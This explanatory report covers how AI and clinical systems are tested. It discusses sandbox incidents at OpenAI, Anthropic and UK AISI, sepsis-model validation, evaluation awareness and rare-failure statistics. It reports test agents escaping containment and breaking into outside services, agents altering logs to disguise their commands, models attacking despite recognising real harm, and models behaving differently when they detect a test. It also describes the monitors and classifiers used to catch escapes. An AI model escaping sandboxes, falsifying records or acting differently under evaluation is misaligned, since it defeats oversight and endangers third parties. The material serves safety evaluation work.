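The investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks and its poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The operator's task was also hard to sustain for hours because it almost never required action, which is the same reason nurses and radiologists miss rare errors. Uber needed to assess the whole test, including both the software and how long one person can stay alert.

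### What a risk assessment of a test should contain

Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to practices covering isolation, checks before a run, clear limits and live monitoring. The table combines these practices with lessons from the OpenAI and AISI incidents.

| Question | Evidence needed before the first run |
|---|---|
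| What could the model do if it tried? | Results from earlier versions, with a margin for improvement |
| What can it reach? | A check of every connection, including shared services |
| Will the boundary hold? | A supervised attempt by the model itself to get out |
| Can runs affect one another? | Separate credentials and storage |
| Can the model finish the task within the rules? | A working solution and a target that is online |
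| Does the model know the limits? | Instructions that name the permitted targets and actions |
| Who will stop the test, and when? | Live monitoring, a named person and a written stopping rule |
| Who could be harmed? | A plan for finding and informing them |

The hospital's data team could answer these questions about its offline test in half a page. The answers would take longer if the team rebuilt the tool as an agent that can send messages, because the team would then have to confirm, for instance, that the copy of the hospital's software cannot page a real surgeon about a made-up patient.

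Anthropic wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement like "You do not have internet access" may turn out to be false. It also recommends having the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox's boundary and then try to escape, offline and under close supervision. This is a sensible way to match the check to the model's ability, but a failed attempt is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure if the model had only an hour and the real test will run thousands of agents for a day each.

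Checking that a task has a solution is difficult because it is not always clear in advance whether someone can exploit a particular software flaw. ExploitGym may therefore include impossible tasks, although this was not the intention. OpenAI could leave out the 198 tasks that no model has solved, but a new model's first success on one of them would be valuable information. A reasonable compromise is to keep these tasks, run them in smaller numbers under stricter isolation, and let the agent report that it is stuck.

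Isolation can also make a test less realistic. If AISI cuts off the internet, it may underestimate what an attacker could do with the model, and a developer may then release the model with too few safeguards. This is the strongest defence of AISI's original choice. But testers could instead provide a stored copy of selected websites or limit access to a short list of permitted addresses. They can also leave some safeguards on. A monitor that ends a run when the agent contacts an outsider would not affect runs that stay within the rules, although a filter that refuses hacking tasks would spoil the measurement.

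### Changes after the incidents

OpenAI is restricting outgoing connections across its research computers and now requires high-risk code to run on isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. It has also expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, which should alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying event. If the on-call teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. This rule addresses the decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

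According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying this incident, and the next one may be different. Some of the other measures, such as a tool that automatically stops a test when nobody responds, were still in development when OpenAI published the report.

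Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own, but both have resumed. A new classifier blocks attempts to escape before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's pre-release tests now also include a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. When training Mythos 5, Anthropic dropped some exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure, partly out of concern that they made it lazy. It has since concluded that dropping them was a mistake.

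Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests, and staff must justify it each time. The institute also announced live monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope, and checks to confirm that each task has a solution. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) sets the standard that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. OpenAI's experience with its package store shows that no single barrier can guarantee this, so the standard only makes sense when applied to several independent layers together.

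### Findings from later reviews

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 full records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the reviewers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

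The review confirms much of what the agents did, but it did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or the company's planned fixes. It therefore provides no outside evidence that the next test will be safer.

The records may also be unreliable. In roughly 7% of those the reviewers evaluated, agents had made small changes so that it looked in places as if they had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though they may refer to different logs. A tester should keep at least one record that the agents cannot alter, such as a log of network traffic on a separate machine.

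METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and gives METR access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. AISI plans to have METR review its own incident as well.

AISI's researchers have recreated their test in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent problems. The researchers recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes everything as simulated. A tester who sees an agent attack a made-up company should therefore raise the risk estimate for the next test and recheck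 the connections before starting it.

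## What test results show about live use

A test is worth its risks only if the result helps predict what the system will do later. Suppose the hospital tool ranks 10,000 old records and makes five dangerous errors. Anyone with the same records can check that count. If the hospital concludes that the tool will also make dangerous errors on about one patient in 2,000 in a working emergency department, it assumes that new patients resemble the old ones, that their data arrive in the same form, and that the old records correctly show who was in danger.

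Singh and colleagues distinguish test results from claims about deployment. A test result describes what the system did in the cases the testers ran, with the safeguards and measurements they used. It supports a claim about deployment only as far as certain assumptions hold, and the paper sorts these assumptions into six groups.

| Assumption | What it means | How it could fail for the hospital tool |
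|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The test reproduces the features that matter | Made-up patients have tidy notes, and real ones often don't |
| Coverage | The testers ran the kinds of case that matter | No test patient had internal bleeding with normal vital signs |
| Observability | The measurements reveal what went wrong | Old records show an admission but not whether a delay did harm |
| Containment | The test can do only limited harm | The copy of the hospital's software can page a real surgeon |
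| Transfer | What held in the test also holds in the target setting | A hospital with much older patients buys the tool |
| Governance | The right people review the full record before a decision | The seller's report leaves out the failed runs |

Containment affects a test's result as well as its safety, because an agent that leaves its test environment is no longer doing the task the testers set.

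A test can be repeatable without its results transferring to live use. If the tool makes the same five errors every time the team reruns the old records, the test is repeatable. But the team could rerun those records a hundred times without finding a problem that occurs only with new patients.

### An agent with simulated accounts

One of Singh and colleagues' four cases is a software agent that uses tools. Its developer tests it in WebArena, a set of self-hosted web applications, and in ToolSandbox, where the effects of one tool call carry over to the next. The agent completes most of its tasks, and the developer wants to claim that it is therefore safe to use with real accounts.

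The paper describes any test environment by eight parts. The last column below is one way to fill them in for this agent.

| Part | What it covers | The agent's test |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Whatever the testers are evaluating | The agent, with its model, instructions and tools |
| Environment model | The world the system acts in | Self-hosted applications and simulated tools |
| Boundary | What keeps the effects inside | No connection to real accounts |
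| Controllable inputs | What the testers can vary | The tasks and the starting state of each application |
| Monitoring | What the testers measure | Every tool call and the state it leaves behind |
| Intervention | How the testers can step in | A time limit and a reset after each run |
| Preserved evidence | What remains for reviewers | Numbered versions of the tasks and complete records of the runs |
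| Residual risk | What the test leaves open | Attacks and permanent actions that no task includes |

Singh and colleagues next grade fifteen kinds of evidence, including timing, reproducibility and containment, as Strong, Moderate, Weak, Absent or Unclear. They treat Unclear as Absent when deciding how far the evidence supports a claim. Only necessary evidence counts, meaning evidence whose failure alone would defeat the argument. The realism of a robot's motors, for example, is irrelevant to an agent that only uses software.

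The agent does well on two points. Complete records make its behaviour easy to observe, and fixed versions of the tasks make the test easy to repeat, so both grades can be Strong. If none of the tasks involve hidden instructions on web pages, the evidence about attacks is Weak. If none involve actions that the agent cannot undo, the evidence about real consequences is Weak too. The developer has no evidence at all that permission controls would limit what the agent can do with a real account, so containment is Absent. The deployment claim can be no stronger than the lowest of these grades:

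min(Strong, Strong, Weak, Weak, Absent) = Absent

Running another thousand tasks of the same kind would not change this. The developer would have to test the permission controls, for instance with dummy accounts on the real services. Even a Strong result on that test would raise the limit only to Weak, and the limit would stay there until the developer improved both of the other poor grades. For now, the evidence supports the narrower claim that the agent can complete the recorded tasks with the tools it had in the test.

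The missing evidence matters because the coding agent that deleted a company's live database was also doing a routine task, and a high score on routine tasks would not have predicted the deletion.

### Whether the weakest-link rule is too strict

The rule prevents a developer from using a large amount of evidence about one thing to hide a lack of evidence about another. Developers are tempted to do this because simulated tasks take far fewer resources to run than tests of permission controls on real services.

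Engineers often build reliable systems from unreliable parts that back each other up. Suppose an agent attempts an unauthorised payment in one run out of 100, and a separate permission gate blocks 95% of these attempts. If the two fail independently, an unauthorised payment goes through in one run out of 2,000. That may be good enough for small payments, even if the agent's own judgement is poor.

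Singh and colleagues allow for this by having the developer claim only that the agent is safe behind this gate, rather than safe in itself. The developer then needs evidence about the gate but may not need any about the agent's judgement. But the gate must be independent of the agent. If the gate is another language model that reads the same web page, one hidden instruction could mislead both. The paper gives a similar warning about robot safety controls that rely on the same sensors as the software they are supposed to check.

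Different tests of the same property can also support each other. The hospital could use practice cases to estimate how many errors nurses catch, then make a separate estimate from later reviews of real cases. If the two estimates agree, an assessor can reasonably give that property a higher grade than either method would justify alone. The rule allows this because it only compares grades after someone has assigned them.

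In another respect the rule is too lenient. If a claim depends on six independent assumptions, each 90% likely to hold, the weakest is still 90% likely, but the chance that all six hold is 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 53%. The rule sets only an upper limit, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that Strong grades on every point would not prove a claim.

The limit is also coarse, which is a bigger practical problem. A claim with one Weak grade and fourteen Strong ones gets the same limit as a claim that is Weak throughout. The paper's grades cover common types of test environment against deployment claims, and no type earned Strong for the realism of its sensors and surroundings, the realism of its machinery, or evidence that simulated results hold in reality. A robot maker whose claim depends on any of these could not get above Moderate with a typical test environment of any type. The rule would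 not help a regulator choose between two such robots, and it does not set how much evidence is enough for a given use.

The rule is therefore good for checking exaggerated claims and choosing the next test, but it is too blunt to decide on a release by itself. After the offline test, for example, the hospital has no evidence about whether nurses catch the tool's errors. Any claim that depends on nurses catching those errors stays at Absent, no matter how many old records the team replays.

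### Sepsis alerts and the definition of success

In 2018, Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital software, released a model to warn staff about sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, for which Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside validation based on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. They compared the model's scores, updated every 15 minutes, with records of which patients developed sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63.

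Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Only about 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight of them to find one case. The model also added little to what clinicians already knew, because it flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

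Different patients were only part of the explanation. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. The team did not consider Epic's analysis wrong on its own terms, but a model that flags sepsis after a doctor has recognised it can score well in such a test and still be of little use as a warning.

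Of the six assumptions, observability failed first. Epic's test measured agreement with billing codes and doctors' orders, while hospitals wanted to know who was about to become seriously ill. The hospital tool could have the same problem if its team counted a ranking as correct whenever it matched the level a nurse had assigned, because repeating a nurse's mistake would then improve the tool's score.

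Later studies broadly confirmed the Michigan result. The *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies with 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. Results varied so much between hospitals that this average is a poor guide to any one of them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in external validations of the first model.

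### The second sepsis model

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUCs were between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. The old model, which ran silently in the background, scored lower than the new one at every site, with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84.

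The new model's test results therefore transferred well on average, but an average is not enough to set up an alarm. The table shows each system's results at the threshold where it caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerted patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
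| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

The result also depends on what counts as one prediction. The figures above measure whether the model gave a warning at some point before a patient developed sepsis, but a nurse has to decide about the alert on the screen. When Wong and colleagues tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next four hours, the AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and staff would have had to respond to between 24 and 69 high scores for each one that was right. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce interruptions considerably, but would not make the alerts more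 accurate.

All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own records, so the study cannot show how it performs without that adjustment. The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. A hospital that quotes the AUC of 0.82 should add that the figure excludes them.

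### What silent runs reveal

A silent run at each hospital could have exposed the weakness of Epic's first model before anyone relied on it, if the hospital had checked the outcomes independently. Scoring the run against the same billing codes would have repeated Epic's error. Few of the evaluations covered by *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* included an independent check of outcomes, and few discussed how staff would interact with the system.

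The kidney model described in *The silent trial* did no better than chance in its silent run because it classified every kidney as obstructed. The team first thought the cause was the younger patients and the different mix of left and right kidneys, but adding age and side to the model barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85 with age and side included, and was almost as high without them.

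A doctor looking at the images might never have considered the file format a medical risk. A team can also pursue a plausible but wrong explanation, such as younger patients, so it is worth testing each suspected cause separately, as this team did.

After retraining, the model caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys in a new group of patients, but it also flagged 46% of the healthy ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on what doctors do with a flag. If they ordered an invasive test each time, many infants would go through it needlessly.

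A silent run cannot answer that question because nobody sees the flags. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent run in Britain's National Health Service. The run removed the risk that clinicians would trust the AI too much, but it produced no evidence of how much they would trust it. The team sensibly used the results to choose settings and prepare a safety case for the next stage.

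A supervised trial can reveal how staff respond to a tool, but those responses make its accuracy harder to measure. Staff who see a sepsis alert may order more blood cultures and antibiotics, and Wong and colleagues used these orders as part of their definition of sepsis. An alert could therefore help produce the diagnosis that makes it count as correct. The team found no change in sepsis rates after the new model started, which makes a large effect unlikely. They would have preferred to run both models silently, with alerts hidden from staff, but the hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care. A silent run is therefore best done before a hospital relies on the tool, though it cannot detect changes in patients or records that happen after it ends.

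### Benchmark scores and real users

Sepsis models take their data from hospital records, but a chatbot depends on what its users choose to tell it, which creates another gap between tests and live use. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in an experiment with 1,298 people in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone at home has to decide what to do about their symptoms, with options ranging from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms in each scenario.

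The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use its usual methods, such as an internet search. When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than the control group's.

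Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, split the drop into steps.

| Who describes the symptoms, and who answers | Correct | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write a complete description, and the model answers once | 95% | |
| Ordinary users write the description, and the model answers once | 83% | 12 points |
| Users and the model have a conversation | 64% | 19 points |
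| Users give their own answer after the conversation | 34% | 30 points |

A better benchmark could measure the first two drops, which total 31 points, by using messages from ordinary people and multi-turn conversations. The last 30 points depend on what people do with the advice, which a developer can measure only by observing them. Raman and colleagues note that the size of each drop depends on the order in which they change the conditions, so the split is a rough guide to what to test first.

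The transcripts show how the information got lost. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out important details. Only some of these users added them later. The models were also inconsistent. When two users sent very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. On average, the models mentioned about two possible conditions per conversation, and only a third of these were correct. The users' final lists were hardly more accurate, so the users had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones.

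Choosing the right action probably matters more for safety than naming the condition, although the fall from 95% to 34% there is the most striking result. On their own, the models chose the correct action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about as often as the control group. The models were poor at this task even without users, which a developer who tested only how well they named conditions would have missed.

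Exam questions and simulated users, the usual substitutes for real users, both predicted the results poorly. On exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80% where people using them scored below 20%, and there was little correlation between the two scores. When language models played the patients, they did better than the real users, varied less, and gave only a weak indication of which scenarios people would find difficult. Simulated users are still a cheap way to find faults, but their success is not good evidence that people will succeed.

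The experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions or give clearer advice, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to a current chatbot. But a higher exam score still would not show that a newer model has closed the gap.

A supervised real-world test or a limited release would come closer to live use. Bean's participants imagined an illness, whereas a real patient feels the pain and can describe it in more detail, but may also panic. Even then, the developer has to measure the right outcome. Raman and colleagues cite a study of health workers who preferred notes written with AI help and reconsidered some of their decisions because of it, but became no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them. The AI help would have looked successful in a trial that measured only satisfaction. A short trial also can't show how people will use a chatbot after months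 of practice, or how often it causes rare but serious harm.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. The original hospital tool cannot do this because it receives vital signs and symptoms but no clues about why someone is running it. The problem would arise if the hospital rebuilt the tool on a general-purpose model that reads the nurses' notes.

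A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in live use because it expects someone to check, or worse because it believes its actions have no real consequences. In tests of ability, it may deliberately do badly or look for a way to cheat.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of live cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.2%, one-fifth of the live rate. If a newer version recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.05%. The developer might take this for a fourfold improvement in safety, although the model still misbehaves in 1% of live cases.

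By 2025, researchers had good evidence that models sometimes recognise tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites findings that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often understood the precise purpose of tests for undesirable goals or behaviour. In one set of such tests, it reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training. These figures include only cases where the model wrote about being tested, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

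In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models read the records and answered questions such as whether the output was meant for a user or an evaluator. Because different questions suited different models, the researchers chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20.

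All twelve models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, with AUCs between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Within each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, newer models did better than older ones. If that trend has continued, models released since then are even better at it.

These figures do not show how often a model recognises a test when nobody asks, or whether it then changes its behaviour. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound, because a model that cannot tell the difference when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. But the bound holds only if the model answers honestly, which they did not test. The records of real use came from public sources, and a company's private traffic may differ.

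All the models in the study rated real sessions with Claude as more realistic than real sessions with GPT or Gemini models. The identity of the model that wrote a session explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings, although it should have explained none. Models that seem to recognise tests may therefore be partly reacting to another model's style. Li and colleagues developed a partial correction and recommend comparing a model with real sessions from its own family where possible.

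Li and colleagues summarise several studies in which researchers found internal signals linked to test awareness and strengthened or suppressed them. This changed the models' behaviour on safety tests, which is evidence that recognising a test affects how a model behaves. Recognition is therefore a practical concern, but the studies do not give a general figure that a developer could use to correct a test score.

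### Tests built from real usage

Testers can make tests out of real conversations. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI proposed removing the model's last reply from a conversation with a user and having a new model write a replacement, which testers can then check for problems. This is the closest a chatbot comes to a silent run, because the new model works on a real request but no user receives its answer.

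The method removes many, but not all, of the clues in artificial tests, such as unnaturally neat instructions. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, and the remaining text was still in the style of the model that wrote it. A new model may notice that the earlier replies are not its own. Nobody has shown how much this affects its behaviour, but developers can reduce the mismatch by using conversations with their own earlier models.

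The method is also better at finding a single bad reply than a conversation that slowly goes wrong, because no user answers the new reply. Agents are harder to test this way because they act as well as write, so testers have to simulate the files, accounts and websites the agents would have used. A poor simulation can again reveal that it is a test.

Internal use and limited release can reveal whether a model behaves differently outside tests. A developer could compare how often the model breaks rules in tests and in ordinary work of similar difficulty. If the rate is 0.2% in tests and 1% in the logs of live work, the developer should raise its risk estimate and distrust other results from the same tests. Matching rates would be reassuring only for the kinds of work in the logs and the violations that monitors can detect. They would be weak evidence about situations that have not yet come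 up, such as an agent's first chance to use an administrator's password.

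## Rare failures and widening access in steps

Even a test that closely matches live use can be too small to reveal a rare failure. The hospital tool would harm 100 patients in a year of production, but its pilot of 4,000 rankings would probably harm none. After a clean pilot, the hospital needs to know how high the rate of harm could still be.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a system has the same unknown chance *p* of failing at each use, and a test of *n* independent uses produces no failure. The chance of that result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians often look for the failure rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

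(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence, meaning that a system with a higher failure rate would have passed the test less than 5% of the time. The actual rate may be far lower than this bound.

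After 5,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/5,000, or 6 failures in 10,000 uses. If people use the system a million times a day, there could still be up to 600 failures a day. Getting the bound down to one failure a day would take 3 million clean trials.

If the hospital's pilot of 4,000 rankings produces no harms, the true rate could still be 7.5 in 10,000, or 300 harms in a year with 400,000 rankings. If the shorter trial on 200 patients produces none, the rate could still be 1.5%, or 750 harmed patients a year in a department that sees 50,000. A trial of that size with no harms can show little more than that the tool isn't disastrous.

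If the test produces one failure instead of none, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

### Trials that repeat each other or leave something out

The rule overstates the evidence when trials are not independent. For example, the 5,000 trials could consist of 50 scenarios run 100 times each. If each scenario either always works or always fails, the test contains only 50 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 6 in 10,000 to about 6%. At a million uses a day, a 6% failure rate would mean 60,000 failures a day.

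In practice, repeated trials are usually only partly alike. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is the number in each group, and *ρ* measures how strongly results within a group agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With groups of 100 and a *ρ* of only 0.1, 5,000 trials count as about 460. The bound is then roughly 0.65%, 11 times the original.

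Unrepresentative trials are a worse problem, because running more of them does not help. Suppose one live user in 100 tries to trick the system and succeeds 5% of the time, but the testers never try. The live failure rate is 5 in 10,000, or 500 failures a day, and the testers could run a million clean trials without detecting it. They should therefore apply the rule separately to each kind of case. If 1% of the 5,000 trials involve tricks, there are only 50 such trials, and the upper bound on their failure rate is 6%.

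A rate based on actual failures can mislead in the same way. The six break-ins in Anthropic's 141,006 runs all depended on a setup error, and four came from the same test. If, hypothetically, 600 runs had this error, the break-in rate among them would be 1 in 100, while the remaining runs, which had no break-ins, would give an upper bound of about 1 in 47,000.

In a new programme of 10,000 runs, the developer should expect 100 attacks if every test environment has the error, and probably none if no environment has it. The pooled rate of 1 in 23,500 would predict fewer than one attack in either case. A pooled rate is useful only if the next programme has the same mix of conditions, which a developer cannot assume if it has just fixed a setup error or is about to make a new one.

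### The miles needed to show that a car is safe

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. At the time, US drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The table gives the distance a fleet would have to drive without each type of event. The distance for deaths is from the report, and the other two are calculated from the report's rates for human drivers using the rule of three.

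| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years and been in 11 crashes.

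Measuring the death rate takes even longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, because (1.96/0.2)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 96. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars that caused a fifth as many deaths per mile would have to drive 44 billion miles.

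Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not prove a car safe before its release. They recommended developing other kinds of evidence, along with rules that can adapt as the technology changes.

The calculation still holds, but fleets are now much larger. In June 2026, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reported that a recall affected 3,871 Waymo vehicles. If that many cars drove day and night at 25 miles per hour, they would cover 275 million miles in about four months. Real cars would take longer because they stop to charge and wait for passengers. Even so, a company can now collect in a few years the evidence that once seemed to require a lifetime, though only after putting thousands of cars on public roads.

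Waymo claims that its vehicles, on trips without a human driver, have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human-driven vehicles, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Injuries are common enough to measure with a large fleet. But neither figure is a death rate, and both are averages over many roads and situations. The article's title suggests that Waymo had serious trouble on freeways despite these averages.

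### Forecasting failures from near misses

Testers learn more from a trial without failures if they also measure how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to do this. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request it refused once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. The paper calls this chance the elicitation probability.

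The method has five steps:

1. Collect a sample of requests, say 1,000, of the kind the model will receive in live use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each one, either by generating many answers or by calculating the chance of a specific harmful answer from the model's own word probabilities.
3. Convert each *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
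4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to rarer requests, such as the top one in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

The invented example below uses only two measured points to show how the extension works. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, from 6 to 4 to 2.67 and so on.

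| Request | Chance of a harmful answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Worst in 100 | 10<sup>−6</sup>, or 1 in a million | Measured |
| Worst in 1,000 | 10<sup>−4</sup>, or 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| Worst in 10,000 | 10<sup>−2.67</sup>, or about 0.2% | Forecast |
| Worst in 100,000 | 10<sup>−1.78</sup>, or about 1.7% | Forecast |

A tester who generated one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly see no harmful answers. The forecast suggests that among 100,000 requests, one will produce a harmful answer about once in every 60 attempts.

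Evaluators can use the same line to forecast how many requests exceed a chosen probability of a harmful answer, and how likely at least one harmful answer is if each request is answered once. That likelihood can be high even if no single request is dangerous. For example, it is about 63% for a million requests that each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared the forecasts with the results for up to 90,000 other requests. For the most dangerous request, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000, that share rose to 86%.

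A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more serious error because they may lead a developer to release a model too early. The new method's estimates were still off by an average factor of about 50 across all settings.

Most of these tests measured the chance of one exact sentence, although a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many different words. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test in which they generated full answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were still accurate, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also used the method to forecast how often different instructions from app developers would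 lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options. That test used multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to them may not reflect what it does when it can act freely.

The method assumes that live requests resemble the test requests. Attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, and customers find new uses for a model, so this assumption will often be wrong. The forecast also depends on only ten data points, so an unlucky sample can distort it. In the experiments, live use was at most a thousand times larger than the test. The researchers expect the line to continue to billions of requests, but going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

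Testers also have to decide which behaviour to look for. The method could have forecast how often a model gives out chemical recipes, but not an attack through a package store, because nobody had thought of one.

It would not suit the original hospital tool either, because the tool always gives the same patient the same ranking. The hospital's data team could use a different kind of near miss, such as emergencies that the tool ranked only just high enough. California similarly requires self-driving car companies to report hard braking and system failures as well as collisions, which gives regulators more data than crashes alone.

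### Buying evidence at a limited cost

Some evidence can only come from live use. Developers can gather it more safely by widening access in steps, each large enough to reveal more than the last but small enough to limit the damage from a bad result.

The table applies the rule of three to an invented service that expects a million uses a day. Each step between the initial tests and the full release lasts ten days. The third column multiplies the number of uses by the bound from the row above.

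| Step | Uses | Failures there could be | Bound if no failure occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 5,000 | None that reach a user | 6 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% of traffic | 10,000 | 6 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 1% of traffic | 100,000 | 30 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 10% of traffic | 1 million | 30 | 3 in a million |
| Everyone | 1 million a day | 3 a day | |

If the developer opened the service to everyone straight after the tests, there could be 600 failures a day. Widening access in steps reduces this to 3 a day but takes a month. If a step follows one with no failures and has *k* times as many uses, it could have about 3*k* failures, so a developer that cannot accept 30 needs to increase use less than tenfold at each step.

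The steps also limit the damage when a failure occurs. Suppose the actual rate is 1 in 10,000 and staff need three days to notice a failure and switch the service off. In that time, about three more failures would occur at 1% of traffic, and 300 at full traffic. Small steps help little if staff can't detect the failures. A patient who waits too long because of a wrong ranking may never appear in an error report, and the hospital would count the case as a success.

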